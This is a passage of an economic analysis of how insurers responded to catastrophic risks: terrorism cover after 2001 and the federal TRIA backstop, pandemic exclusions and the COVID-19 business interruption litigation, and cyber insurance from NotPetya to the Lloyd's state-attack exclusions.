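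Chicago's insurer offered the first $150 million of cover at a very high price and withdrew the other $600 million. At the new rate, the old $750 million of cover would have cost $34.75 million a year. Knorr was asking for federal help and had reason to choose a striking example, but he also said that other major airports had received similar quotes. The city's insurer for a toll bridge sent a notice of non-renewal and could say only that the new price would be at least 30% higher.

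Lost capital explains some of this. Webel gives the surplus of American property and casualty insurers at the start of 2002 as $293.5 billion. The total loss was about 11% of that, and foreign reinsurers had paid a large part of it. The loss was serious but did not cripple the industry as a whole, and a general shortage of capital should have affected every kind of catastrophe cover. Insurers did raise their prices for other risks, but they excluded only terrorism.

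Insurers said they were withdrawing from terrorism cover because they could not price it. GAO's *Terrorism Insurance* (2002) reports that they believed nobody could estimate how often attacks would happen or how much they would cost. In surveys by Kunreuther and colleagues, professionals who faced this kind of double uncertainty mostly asked for a higher premium and seldom refused cover, but the survey questions capped the possible loss. The 11 September attacks had caused claims on property, aviation, liability, life and workers' compensation policies all at once, so an insurer that had treated these as separate risks could no longer say what its largest possible loss was.

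### Did the missing cover hurt the economy?

Lenders often require a borrower to insure the building that secures a loan, so a gap in cover might stop construction as well as expose owners to losses. In its February 2002 testimony, GAO said cover was disappearing, particularly for large businesses. PropertyCasualty360's *GAO* (2002) adds that, according to the agency, property companies and commercial lenders were struggling to find enough cover at any price, and that the resulting "economic drag" could slow the recovery.

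The best-known doubter was J. Robert Hunter, insurance director of the Consumer Federation of America and a former federal insurance administrator. He had at first supported a federal scheme. Hunter (2002) recalls telling two Senate committees that it was too risky to wait and see whether the economy would suffer without one. Congress did not act, so he could watch how the market behaved without a scheme.

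In a letter to the Senate in the spring of 2002, the Federation and another consumer group said that a lively market was developing. They acknowledged that skyscrapers still had difficulty getting cover and that rates were somewhat high for mid-sized and large businesses. But they cited a Federal Reserve survey as evidence that the problem had had little effect on banks' willingness to finance commercial projects or on the demand for loans (*Industry Critical Of Terrorism Coverage Letter*, PropertyCasualty360, 2002). An insurers' association replied that the letter relied on incomplete statistics and that shortages persisted (*AAI Says Consumer Group's Claim Is Misleading*, Insurance Journal, 2002).

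A year after the attacks, the Federation withdrew its support for a broad federal scheme. Its new study found that terrorism cover was widely available, even for many skyscrapers and airlines, that rates were falling, and that banks were lending freely to businesses whether or not they had cover, according to CU Times' *CFA report says there is no terrorism insurance crisis* (2002).

The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to, because GAO was mainly worried about large businesses a few weeks after the January renewals, while the Federation was describing the whole market half a year later. Those who doubted that loans had stalled had the better evidence, since the Federal Reserve had asked the banks and GAO was mostly warning about what might happen. But loans made without insurance are weak evidence that the market had recovered, because the owners and their banks now carried the risk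 and the damage would have appeared only after a second attack.

Later figures also suggest that many businesses had no terrorism cover. In 2003, when the law already required insurers to offer it, only 27% of policies included it. Even so, the fall in rates during 2002 is the best sign that insurers might have come back on their own. Congress passed the law in November 2002, before it was clear whether they would.

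### How the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act would pay

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act requires every insurer that sells the main kinds of commercial cover to offer to include terrorism, on terms that do not differ materially from those for other causes of loss. The insurer may set its own price, subject to state rules on rates, and the customer may refuse the terrorism cover. In return, the government reinsures part of the loss without charging a premium.

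The government pays only if the Treasury Secretary certifies an act of terrorism and insured losses from certified acts exceed $200 million in the year. An act must cause at least $5 million of insured losses to be certified. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the relevant kinds of cover. Above that, the government pays 80% of the insurer's losses and the insurer pays 20%. Once total insured losses reach $100 billion in a year, neither the government nor an insurer that has met its deductible owes anything more. Policyholders bear any losses left unpaid.

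Afterwards the Treasury recovers some or all of its money through a surcharge on commercial policies. The threshold for mandatory recovery is $58.7 billion for 2026 or the total insured loss, whichever is lower. If insurers have paid less than this, the Treasury must collect 140% of the difference. It may also choose to recover more.

Suppose ten insurers each collect $5 billion a year in relevant premiums, and one attack costs each of them $3 billion. Each insurer pays its $1 billion deductible and a fifth of the remaining $2 billion, for a total of $1.4 billion. The government pays the other $1.6 billion. Across all ten, insurers pay $14 billion and the government pays $16 billion. Because the $30 billion loss is below $58.7 billion, the Treasury must recover 140% of its $16 billion, or $22.4 billion.

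The table compares this with the original rules of 2003, when the deductible was 7%, the federal share was 90%, the threshold was $10 billion and there was no extra 40%. The last column shows an attack three times as large.

| | $30 billion loss, 2003 rules | $30 billion loss, 2026 rules | $90 billion loss, 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers pay | $6.2 billion | $14 billion | $26 billion |
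| Government pays at first | $23.9 billion | $16 billion | $64 billion |
| Government must recover | $3.9 billion | $22.4 billion | $45.8 billion |
| Final cost to taxpayers | $20 billion | None (a gain of $6.4 billion) | $18.2 billion |

Congress has turned a large subsidy into something closer to an expensive emergency loan, except for attacks much bigger than those of 2001. The loan still matters a great deal to an insurer worried about staying solvent. An insurer in the last column has $9 billion of claims but pays only $2.6 billion of them, and it can calculate its share in advance.

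The Act did nothing to help insurers estimate the chance of an attack, yet after it passed, prices fell and cover became more common. This suggests that insurers had withdrawn more because the potential loss was open-ended than because they did not know its probability. The evidence is weakened by the law's requirement that insurers offer cover, but they could still have charged prices nobody would pay, and they mostly did not.

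The duty to offer terrorism cover also worked better than a similar duty had in California, where insurers escaped it after the Northridge earthquake by giving up home insurance altogether. The Treasury has seen no sign that the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act discourages companies from selling commercial insurance. The obvious difference is that California at first imposed the duty without taking on any of the risk.

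### Twelve days without the Act

The Act was meant to last three years, to give private insurers time to rebuild capacity. Congress extended it in 2005 and 2007 but let it expire at the end of 2014, and the President signed the next extension 12 days later. Insurers had already filed conditional exclusions with state regulators. These would remove terrorism cover if the Act lapsed, and Webel reports that the lapse activated them.

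By then more than 13 years had passed since the attacks, so insurers were very unlikely to still be short of capital because of them. They had also been charging for terrorism cover since 2003 without a large loss. If they had come to see terrorism as an ordinary risk they could price, they would not have needed the exclusions. The exclusions therefore support the view that much of the supply of cover depended on the backstop.

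The lapse does not show how much terrorism cover insurers would have withdrawn if Congress had not renewed the Act. It lasted less than two weeks, and most people expected renewal. An exclusion costs little to prepare, and an insurer might well have waived it to keep a good customer. Webel notes that competition could lead some companies to cover terrorism without the Act, since about a third of the terrorism cover sold within ordinary policies carries no separate charge.

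Some insurers already sell terrorism policies that the Act does not support. The Federal Insurance Office counted 3,865 of these in 2025, with premiums of $212 million, compared with roughly $4.7 billion for cover under the Act. A private market can therefore exist, but it is small, and some customers may use it because its policies can pay for an attack that the Treasury Secretary never certifies. That is a real advantage, as no Secretary has yet certified an attack.

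Reinsurers provide another test, because the Act neither requires them to cover terrorism nor reimburses them. Treasury studies estimated that they offered $4 billion to $6 billion of terrorism reinsurance nationwide in 2005 and only $6 billion to $8 billion in 2014. By 2023, insurers other than captives (companies that insure their own parent firms) reported terrorism reinsurance contracts with combined limits of $76.6 billion for a single loss. That figure is not comparable with the earlier ones because it adds up every insurer's contracts, but the Federal Insurance Office has concluded that reinsurers have become more willing to cover terrorism. This took more than a decade, and about 70% of the reinsurance they now sell to these insurers applies above the deductible, where the government has promised to pay four-fifths of the loss.

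Even with the backstop, most commercial policies exclude nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological damage, whether terrorism or an accident causes it. The Act allows this because it only requires insurers to treat terrorism like other causes of loss. A business can therefore buy terrorism cover and still have no protection against a radioactive "dirty bomb". Attacks with these weapons are the most likely way for terrorists to cause a very large loss, and in 2008 GAO found insurers generally unwilling to cover them because of uncertainty about the risk and the potential for catastrophic losses. Reinsurance for such attacks remains scarce.

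The Act is next due to expire at the end of 2027. Insurers and their customers were already negotiating policies that would run beyond that date. A coalition of policyholders told the Treasury that late renewals of the Act had previously led to "springing exclusions", which would cancel terrorism cover midway through a policy if the Act ended.

This time Congress acted early. In June 2026 the House approved its own extension by 373 votes to 15 (Recamara, 2026, *Senate committee clears TRIA extension as brokers flag market uncertainty*). The committee's version of that bill would have raised the minimum loss for certification to $10 million from 2029, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026). The Senate passed a simpler bill by unanimous consent on 28 September (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism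 Insurance Backstop*), and the House accepted it on 8 December. It will extend the programme until 2034 if the President signs it (Hemenway, 2026, *Extension of Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Heads to President's Desk*).

### What businesses buy and what they pay

Take-up rose from 27% of policies in 2003 to about 60% in 2006. Since then the trend has depended on what one counts. The Federal Insurance Office's figures, which leave out workers' compensation because every such policy includes terrorism, show:

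| Share that includes terrorism cover | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of policies | About 80% | 76% |
| Premiums | 63% | 56% |
| Total property cover | 75% | 41% |
| Total liability cover | 68% | 77% |

Small businesses hold most of the policies, so the first row mainly describes them. The fall in the third row suggests that owners of expensive property are refusing the offer more often. The Treasury does not know why. Its advisory committee has suggested that some of this cover may have moved to a different kind of insurer, in which case the decline is smaller than it looks.

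Price is an unlikely reason for businesses to refuse terrorism cover. According to survey data that Webel cites, the median charge for it fell from more than 7% of a business's property premium in 2003 to around 3% in 2013. Between 2023 and 2025, the charge averaged 2.3% to 2.8% of the total premium where insurers made one, and they made no charge for about 31% of cover, measured by premium. Insurers also included terrorism cover free before the 2001 attacks, but they now do so knowingly and with government backing.

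Businesses that insurers see as likely targets often buy a separate terrorism policy. In 2025 such policies cost an average of $554 per $1 million of cover under the Act, against $27 for cover inside an ordinary policy. The Chicago airports paid $167 per $1 million before the attacks and were quoted $46,333 in October 2001. Airport liability cover differs from cover for an office tower, but the comparison gives some idea of how far the panic price was from the price the market settled on with federal support.

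### Subsidy and moral hazard

Consumer Federation of America (2004) still opposed the Act after it passed, calling it "free terrorism reinsurance backed by taxpayer dollars" and recommending that it be allowed to expire. According to the risk models it cited, private insurers would be responsible for all terrorism losses outside nine large cities by 2005, so most of the country had little need of the scheme.

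The value of the reinsurance depends on whether it is measured by the cost to taxpayers or by the price a private company would charge. In the $90 billion example, taxpayers ultimately lose $18.2 billion. If such an attack had a 1% chance each year, the expected cost would be $182 million a year, or about 4% of what businesses now pay for terrorism cover. But the government must first provide $64 billion. A private reinsurer holding that much capital would need $6.4 billion a year to earn a 10% return, which is more than all the terrorism premiums under the Act. A company with many other risks could hold less capital, but this calculation helps explain why no private replacement has appeared.

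Insurers have earned about $64 billion in terrorism premiums since 2003, and captives another $13 billion, while the government has paid nothing and charged nothing. Large profits in years without an attack weaken the argument that the federal promise must be free, though they don't prove that insurers overcharge, since an insurer of tail risks should make money in nearly every year. Hunter (2004) describes running a federal programme in the early 1970s that reinsured inner-city property against riots. The programme charged insurers a premium based on the risk, and taxpayers made a profit. Pool Re's members also pay for their cover, and since 2019 Pool Re has passed a little of the risk on to investors through catastrophe bonds.

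With the surcharge, the objection on behalf of taxpayers applies only to the largest attacks. The surcharge is less fair to other businesses, because every holder of a relevant commercial policy would pay it, including those who had refused terrorism cover. A warehouse owner in Nebraska could have to help pay to rebuild an insured tower in Manhattan. The best reply, from Knorr's testimony, is that terrorists choose particular buildings but direct their attacks at the whole nation, so the whole nation should share the cost.

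Moral hazard is the tendency of people to take less care when someone else will pay for the damage. Because the government takes most of the loss, insurers might cover too many buildings in one district or charge too little there. For a large insurer, the deductible is a strong safeguard against this. In the worked example, each company loses $1 billion before it receives any federal money, so it has good reason to watch how much it insures on one street.

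The safeguard is much weaker for captives. They collect little in premiums relative to the cover they provide, so their deductibles are small. The Treasury asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary attack on Newark, New Jersey. Captives expected $408 million of claims, of which the government would have paid 68%. The large domestic insurers expected $560 million and would have received nothing from the government. A company with a prominent building can therefore get far more out of the backstop by insuring itself through a captive than by buying a policy from a large insurer, although the Treasury would later recover the money from policyholders in general.

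Charging higher premiums for the most likely targets might reduce risk less for terrorism than for floods or fires. If owners respond by guarding a building better, terrorists can attack a different one, so some of the security spending only moves the risk to neighbours. This is a reason to expect less from risk-based pricing here than from the inspections of nuclear plants, although such pricing would still discourage businesses from crowding into the most obvious targets.

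## Pandemics: excluded after SARS, uninsured when COVID-19 came

Most American insurers excluded pandemics from business interruption insurance long before COVID-19, after the SARS outbreak, which had cost them very little. They had excluded terrorism only after it cost them tens of billions of dollars. Business interruption insurance replaces a firm's lost profit and pays its continuing expenses, usually while the firm repairs damage from something like a fire. Some policies also cover closures caused by infectious disease.

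### SARS and the virus exclusion

The SARS outbreak of 2003 emptied hotels in much of East Asia, and a few of them had insurance for it. Mandarin Oriental (2003), which then ran 18 luxury hotels, announced that October that it had settled its claims for $16 million. Its cover had already narrowed on 1 July, when it could not renew its policies with the same scope. Other hotels spent years in court. Hong Kong's highest court ruled that their cover ran only from the date SARS became a notifiable disease, one that doctors must report to the authorities, according to Clyde & Co's *"Trigger date" for insurance of SARS business interruption losses* (2012).

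The Los Angeles Times' *Special Event Insurers Exclude SARS Coverage* reports that insurers of concerts and trade shows began excluding SARS from new policies within weeks, without waiting for renewals, when it had killed 170 people worldwide. A broker said the insurers did not understand the disease and would take on no risk until they knew more. Claims the size of Mandarin Oriental's were far too small to drain the industry's capital, so insurers more likely withdrew because the risk was ambiguous and because they had discovered that one disease could close hotels in several countries at once.

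American property insurers followed three years later. In July 2006 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording, filed an exclusion for loss caused by "any virus, bacterium or other microorganism" capable of causing disease. The circular announcing it, *New Endorsements Filed to Address Exclusion of Loss Due to Virus*, mentions SARS, avian flu and "the specter of pandemic" (Podoshen (2006)). A second drafting body filed a similar exclusion that November with avian flu in mind (Insurance Journal (2006)).

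Insurers were free to ignore both texts, and a few did. But a 2020 survey by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners found that 83% of business interruption policies excluded viruses or pandemics and 98% required physical loss. Many owners "didn't realize that they had been excluded from viruses", Kunreuther told Penn Today. Washington State's insurance commissioner, Mike Kreidler, was not sure that regulators had understood how far insurers had gone, according to Bloomberg Law's *Insurance Policies Stacked Against Covid-19 Claims*.

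Whether the exclusion took anything away depends on what the older wording covered. ISO said that property policies had never paid for losses of this kind, and that the exclusion would only stop claims that insurers had not intended to cover. The restaurant chain California Pizza Kitchen (2023) asked in a court filing what purpose an express exclusion would then have served. Removing doubt is a good purpose, and ISO said in its circular that courts sometimes read the existing pollution exclusion narrowly. But if there was doubt, customers whose policies neither expressly covered nor excluded such losses had some chance of being paid, and the exclusion took that chance away.

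### A local outbreak and a national lockdown

Many British policies expressly covered disease. When insurers refused to pay for COVID-19, the Financial Conduct Authority, a regulator, brought a test case on behalf of policyholders, using 21 sample wordings. A typical clause covered losses resulting from any case of a notifiable disease within 25 miles of the premises.

The insurers argued that the government had closed businesses because of the whole national epidemic. It would have closed a given restaurant even without the cases nearby, they said, so those cases had not caused the restaurant's loss. For example, if the country had 10,000 cases when the lockdown began and 20 of them were within 25 miles of the restaurant, the lockdown would have happened without those 20. But the same argument applies to almost every other restaurant. It implies that hardly any group of local cases caused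 the lockdown, although all the cases together plainly did.

In its January 2021 judgment in *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others*, the UK Supreme Court treated every case of COVID-19 up to the date of a government measure as an equally effective cause of that measure, according to the court's own summary. One case inside a policy's radius was therefore enough to establish causation.

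The insurers also disputed the size of the loss. Policies measure it by estimating what the firm would have earned if the insured event had not happened, and the insurers argued that customers would have stayed at home even without any local cases. The judges ruled that the estimate must leave out everything with the same underlying cause, which meant comparing the restaurant's takings with those of a year without COVID-19. To do so, they overruled a 2010 decision that an insurer did not have to pay a hurricane-damaged New Orleans hotel for income it would have lost anyway because the city around it was wrecked. Two of the judges, Lord Hamblen and Lord Leggatt, had taken part in that earlier case.

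The judgment potentially affected 370,000 policyholders and more than 60 insurers, according to JD Supra. A clause tied to a 25-mile radius looks like cover for local outbreaks, a risk an insurer can pool across the country. After the ruling, one event could trigger all these clauses at once.

### Does a virus damage a building?

American cases mostly depended on a different phrase. The standard policy pays for income lost through "direct physical loss of or damage to" property, and restaurants argued that losing the use of their dining rooms counted. The disease clauses in the British case did not require physical loss or damage, which largely explains why the results differed.

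Early on, the virus exclusion made a large difference. By late October 2020, judges had ruled on insurers' requests to dismiss 45 of the lawsuits in a University of Pennsylvania database (Baker, 2021, *Update on Dismissals and Answers in the Covid Business Interruption Coverage Cases*). They dismissed 24 of the 29 cases where the policy had a virus exclusion, but only 7 of the 16 where it did not. Insurers later won even more often. In a later count from the same database, reported in JD Supra's *COVID-19 Business Interruption Coverage Litigation*, they had won over 76% of 176 such rulings in state courts and over 95% of 570 in federal courts, mostly because judges found no physical loss or damage.

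Nearly all state supreme courts, which have the last word on insurance contracts, agreed. Pennsylvania's highest court considered the case of a dental practice whose policy paid for lost income during a "period of restoration", the time needed to repair or replace the property or move elsewhere. No such period can begin if nothing needs repair, so the court required some physical alteration of the property (National Law Review's *COVID-19 Business Interruption Cases Reach the End of the Road* (2025)). New York's highest court would also accept complete and persistent dispossession (Russell and Mann's *Policies Covering Direct Physical Loss Do Not Apply to COVID Business Interruption* (2024)), but a restaurant selling takeaway meals has not been dispossessed.

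Vermont's supreme court became the first to let a claim go forward, in 2022, according to Anderson Kill (2023), a law firm that represents policyholders. North Carolina's went further in December 2024. It held that a reasonable restaurant owner could take "direct physical loss" to include losing the use of the premises under government orders. Because the policy had no virus exclusion, the court read the ambiguity in the policyholder's favour (Carrier Management (2024)). On the same day it enforced a contamination exclusion against another business. So the 2006 wording was decisive in North Carolina, while in most other states insurers would probably have won without it.

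A few businesses had bought policies with clauses on disease. One of them, Mandarin Oriental, had evidently found some disease cover again after 2003. In September 2024, a federal judge refused to dismiss its COVID-19 claim, which relied on a contagious disease clause (Insurance Journal, 2024).

### Why business closures are hard to pool

In the spring of 2020, the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, the insurers' trade group, estimated what its members would owe if lawmakers cancelled the exclusions and the requirement of physical damage. It put the total for firms with 100 or fewer employees at $255 billion to $431 billion a month. All commercial property premiums in the main lines were about $6 billion a month, and the combined capital of all American home, car and business insurers was roughly $800 billion, according to Intelligent Insurer. *Analysis Says COVID-19 BI Losses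 Dwarf Insurance Industry Premiums* also gives the association's estimate for firms with up to 500 employees.

The industry used these figures in lobbying to defeat state and city proposals that would have made it pay (Carrier Management, 2020), and they look too high. They can be roughly checked against the fall in national output, because the profit and payroll that a closed firm claims are most of what it contributes to that output. *Consumer Behavior, the Macroeconomy, and the Uninsurability of Pandemic-Related Business Income Losses* (Hartwig, Gordon and Eisenhuth, 2021) reports that output fell by nearly a third in the second quarter of 2020 and values the fall at $7 trillion. But a third is the annualised rate, which assumes the same fall four quarters running. The fall within the quarter was under 10%, or about $500 billion, which is $170 billion a month.

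| Estimate | Loss per month | Time until $800 billion runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Trade group, firms with up to 100 employees | $255–431 billion | 1.9 to 3.1 months |
| Trade group, firms with up to 500 employees | $393–668 billion | 1.2 to 2 months |
| All firms, from the fall in output | About $170 billion | 4.7 months |

The last row understates the losses of closed firms because it subtracts the gains of businesses that did well. Even so, paying for a single quarter's losses would have used up more than half of the capital that also backs every fire, car and hurricane policy in the country.

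The premium formula gives a rough price for pandemic insurance. Disease modellers cited by Insurance Journal (2026) put the chance of another pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 at close to one in three over ten years, or about 4% a year. If such a pandemic cost insurers $500 billion, their expected loss would be $20 billion a year. They would also need another $480 billion of capital, and a 10% return on it would add $48 billion a year. The total, $68 billion, is nearly as much as American businesses were paying for all their commercial property insurance ($71 billion). Reinsurance would not reduce the price much, because businesses in other countries would be closed in the same months.

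Trout argues that life insurers fared better in the pandemic because they model epidemics, for which Europe's solvency rules make them hold capital. The models probably helped, but life insurers also faced a smaller loss. By mid-2021 COVID-19 had killed a little over 600,000 Americans, about one in 550, and many were old people, who tend to have less life insurance. *The Impact of COVID-19 on Small Business Outcomes and Expectations* (Bartik et al., 2020) found that 43% of the small businesses surveyed in the first weeks had temporarily closed. A life insurer that foresaw the pandemic could afford to pay the claims, but business interruption insurers would have needed the $480 billion even if they had foreseen it equally well.

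### Cover that was on sale before 2020

In May 2018 the broker Marsh, the reinsurer Munich Re and Metabiota, a firm that models epidemics, launched a policy called PathogenRX. Businesses could tailor it to particular places, diseases and expenses (Insurance Journal's *New Marsh Coverage Protects Businesses From Pandemic Losses* (2018)). It was parametric, meaning it paid an agreed sum when a measured event passed a set level, and it did not require physical damage. Marsh offered it to hotels, casinos and sports businesses, but no company bought it, according to Insurance Journal's *This Insurance Would Have Helped in Coronavirus Crisis But Nobody Bought It* (2020).

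The failure before 2020 was therefore at least partly due to low demand. Owners who thought their ordinary policy covered a pandemic had no reason to buy another. A parametric policy also leaves the buyer with basis risk, the chance of suffering a loss without a payout because the measure stays below the trigger. High prices may also have deterred buyers, in which case the sellers were partly responsible.

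The All England Club, which runs the Wimbledon tennis championships, is the famous exception. Its event cancellation policy covered pandemics. According to press reports, it had paid roughly £1.5 million a year in premiums since SARS, and it collected about £114 million, or 76 years' worth of premiums, when it cancelled the 2020 tournament. Tournament organisers have an unusually strong reason to buy this cover, since two weeks bring in most of their income for the year and they can't make up for a cancelled event later.

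Once the new virus appeared, buyers wanted more cover than insurers would sell. While the virus was still confined to China, Gunther Kraut, the head of Munich Re's epidemic unit, decided against selling cover for it elsewhere, according to an account quoted by the blog Isegoria. Risk managers were soon calling Marsh every day, but they could insure only against some future disease. Marsh warned that Munich Re would run out of capacity even for that unless other insurers and investors joined in. The refusal to cover COVID-19 is weak evidence about how insurers treat tail risks, because by then anyone who wanted to buy cover was almost certain to suffer a loss.

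Investors had taken on some pandemic risk through the World Bank, which issued the first pandemic bonds in 2017 with help from Marsh's parent company (South 2021). The bonds and related contracts could provide up to $425 million for poor countries. For a coronavirus, they paid only if deaths passed set thresholds in more than one country, the outbreak was still growing, and at least 12 weeks had passed since it began. COVID-19 met these conditions in the spring of 2020, and the bonds paid out $196 million. The money was divided among 64 countries, about $3 million each, and arrived after the disease had spread around the world. Investors honoured the contract, but the trigger and the small sums were disappointing. The World Bank did not issue a second series.

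### The backstop that Congress did not pass

Property owners and other business groups were asking for a federal backstop by April 2020 (The Real Deal's *Real estate is waking up to pandemic insurance* (2020)). The main bill, the Pandemic Risk Insurance Act, was modeled on the terrorism scheme. Insurers could choose to take part, and the government would pay 95% of their losses above a deductible, up to a total of $750 billion a year. Marsh's *Building Pandemic Resilience* argued for such a partnership, which would also have given brokers like Marsh a new product to sell.

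The insurers' trade group wanted the government to send aid directly to businesses instead. Hartwig and colleagues, two of whom worked for the group, objected that proposals like the bill could leave insurers with tens of billions of dollars of losses and threaten their stability. This is not very convincing given the bill's terms, because five per cent of $750 billion is $37.5 billion, and insurers survived a loss of about that size in 2001 with much less capital, though the bill's deductibles would add to the total.

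They had better arguments about what the policies would cover. In one study they cite, most of the fall in small firms' income up to May 2020 came from nationwide causes rather than state orders, because customers were staying away by choice. A policy that paid only for compulsory closure would have left out much of the damage, but one that paid for any loss of customers would have insured firms against recessions. Adjusters would also have had to examine millions of claims at once. The government's emergency payroll loans, by contrast, provided $525 billion to 5.2 million borrowers in 2020, and nobody had to work out what each firm would have earned without the virus.

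Those loans also make a private market harder to build. About three-quarters of small businesses received them without having paid a premium, so an owner deciding whether to buy pandemic cover today can reasonably expect similar help next time.

Congress did not pass the bill. Ordinary property policies still commonly exclude pandemics, so businesses that want cover have to buy it separately. In early 2026, Munich Re's syndicate at Lloyd's of London announced a Pandemic Consortium, through which several insurers share the risk of parametric policies. The triggers are a World Health Organization (WHO) report of a new outbreak, a WHO declaration of a public health emergency, and official restrictions in the area the policy covers. The last trigger ties payment to closures, which should reduce basis risk, but a hotel whose guests stay away before any restrictions could still go unpaid.

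## Cyber attacks: exclusions in a market that kept growing

Once insurers excluded pandemics, businesses could buy very little cover for them. Insurers also removed cyber attacks from many ordinary property policies, but they were already selling separate cyber policies and went on to sell far more of them. These policies typically pay to restore data, replace income lost while systems are down, and settle lawsuits over stolen records. *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026) reports that American cyber premiums came to about $9.46 billion in 2025.

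### NotPetya and Merck's property insurance

In June 2017, attackers hid malicious code in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. The code, known as NotPetya, spread to companies around the world within hours and scrambled the data on the computers it reached. The American drug maker Merck lost the use of about 40,000 computers and claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers.

Merck made the claim on its property insurance. Its policies covered all risks of loss, including the destruction of data and software, and did not exclude cyber attacks. Merck therefore avoided a dispute over whether anything had been damaged, which restaurants later lost over COVID-19. Its insurers relied instead on an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents. The American and British governments had blamed the attack on Russia's military.

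A New Jersey trial court ruled for Merck in December 2021. Insurers knew that states carried out cyber attacks but had barely changed the war exclusion in many years, so the judge held that Merck could reasonably expect it to apply only to traditional warfare. An appeal court agreed in May 2023 that the exclusion required some kind of military action. The insurers still contesting the claim settled in January 2024, shortly before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case.

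Trout puts the total insured losses from NotPetya at $3 billion, so Merck's claim alone was nearly half of them. As described earlier, Lloyd's of London told its underwriters in 2019 to affirm or exclude cyber cover in every policy. According to the law firm Fenwick, insurers replaced silent cover with exclusions, cyber endorsements (clauses that add some cover to another policy) and stand-alone cyber policies. For ordinary attacks, insurers were mostly correcting their failure to charge for the cover, since customers could still buy it. But a company as large as Merck probably lost some cover altogether, because few businesses, if any, could buy $1.4 billion of stand-alone cyber cover.

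### The attacks that Lloyd's excluded

The new policies raised the same question about war. In August 2022, Lloyd's told its underwriters to exclude certain state-backed attacks from every stand-alone cyber policy starting or renewing from 31 March 2023. It said harmful code could spread so widely that the losses would far exceed what insurers could absorb.

The policies must exclude losses from war and from state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function or its security capabilities. A retailer still has cover if a foreign intelligence service shuts down its website alone, but may have none if the same service disables a country's banks and power supply, even though the retailer's own loss is no larger.

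Each policy must also state whether it covers computers outside the impaired country. This would have decided Merck's claim, because NotPetya disrupted Ukrainian ministries, banks and transport, arguably enough to meet the threshold, but many of Merck's computers were outside Ukraine. The trade association for Lloyd's underwriters had published four model clauses. The strictest excludes all losses from state cyber operations, and the most generous still covers bystanders abroad.

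Lloyd's left each policy to set out how the insurer and the policyholder would decide which state was behind an attack. Under the model clauses, they first consider whether the government of the country where the damaged computers are has blamed a state. Until it does, the insurer may rely on an objectively reasonable inference about which state was responsible. The insurer has to prove that the exclusion applies.

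Brokers and their customers objected that governments accuse other states when it suits their diplomacy, and often take a long time to do so. The United States publicly blamed Russia for NotPetya about eight months after the attack, and a company with no income could fail while waiting that long for its insurer to decide. Brokers and customers also complained that nobody could say in advance what "significantly impair" meant. In 2023 the association published alternative versions of its clauses without the attribution wording. This removed the dispute about procedure but left the insurer and the customer to argue about the evidence in court.

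The *2026 TRIP Effectiveness Report* (2026), a letter to the US Treasury from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, accepts that insurers cannot model state attacks but argues for much narrower exclusions. These would apply only where there is major combat between states and a clear geographic boundary. Insurers have paid claims for attacks attributed to states, and most such attacks fall well short of the Lloyd's threshold. The exclusion therefore makes little difference to buyers in a normal year, but could leave them with no payout in the worst year.

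By the test set out at the start, this is a withdrawal from one part of the risk. It came eight months after the trial court ruled for Merck and six months after Russia's full invasion of Ukraine, and no cyber catastrophe had drained insurers' capital. Lloyd's said the losses could be too large to absorb, which is the reason we would expect if solvency limits caused the withdrawal. The insurer Canopius has since launched a policy specifically for cyber war. Such policies would undo the withdrawal only if customers could buy nearly as much cover through them as through their ordinary cyber policies.

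### Premiums and claims since 2015

Insurers mostly repriced everything else. The figures below come mainly from state regulators. The 2017 premium is an estimate. It uses the 2019 premium, calculated from the 2020 total and growth rate in Insurance Journal's *Top 20 Cyber Insurers in U.S. Including Loss Ratios* (2021), because premiums changed little between 2017 and 2019.

| Year | American cyber premiums | Loss ratio | Prices |
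|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | About $3 billion | 32.4% | Stable |
| 2020 | $4.1 billion | About 67% | Rising |
| 2021 | About $6.5 billion | About 66% | Rising very fast |
| 2024 | $9.14 billion | 48.7% | Starting to fall |
| 2025 | $9.46 billion | 53% | Falling |

Trout argues that insurers had priced catastrophic attacks fairly well, because the loss ratio in 2017 was lower than in the years before, despite NotPetya. Among the insurers writing the largest and most complex policies from 2015 to 2017, only the worst 5% paid more in claims than they collected in premiums, and those insurers usually recovered within a year or two.

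The figure for 2017 is much weaker evidence than it looks, because it covers only cyber policies and Merck had claimed on its property insurance. If American cyber policies had covered the whole $3 billion, their loss ratio would have risen by about 100 percentage points. That exaggerates the effect, since many victims were in other countries, but the loss ratio clearly depended a lot on which policies the victims held. The failed software update by the security company CrowdStrike in 2024 is a better test, because far more companies had cyber policies by then. It cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion and did not cause large price increases.

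Ransomware hit insurers harder. Criminals lock a company's files and demand payment to release them, and during the pandemic many employees worked from home on poorly protected systems. The loss ratio rose to about two-thirds in 2020 and stayed there in 2021. Average prices in the United States more than doubled in the year to late 2021, according to the broker Marsh. GAO reported in 2021 that insurers had also cut their limits for riskier customers such as hospitals and schools, and had set separate, lower limits for ransomware. Ransomware claims had already surged in 2019, before the pandemic, though Trout attributes the losses to a failure to foresee it. *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos*, by the cyber-risk modelling firm CyberCube, says insurers only faced up to the 2019 claims when their annual results came out in early 2020.

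Buyers paid the higher prices, and total premiums more than doubled between 2020 and 2023. New insurers and reinsurers then entered the market, and competition began to push prices down. In 2024 total American premiums fell for the first time, by 7%, although the number of claims rose by almost 40%, according to Business Insurance's *Cyber insurance premiums fall in U.S. for first time, up globally*. Premiums fell because insurers were charging less for almost the same number of policies, which is the opposite of withdrawing.

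The number of policies then rose by 33% in 2025, to 5.84 million. Most of the new ones were endorsements, which make up 63% of policies and bring in 4% of premiums. That is roughly $80 to $100 a year each, so they can't provide much cover. Domestic insurers' premiums rose by 5.3%, but Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026) reports that the market was basically flat after accounting for the insurer Beazley moving existing business to the United States.

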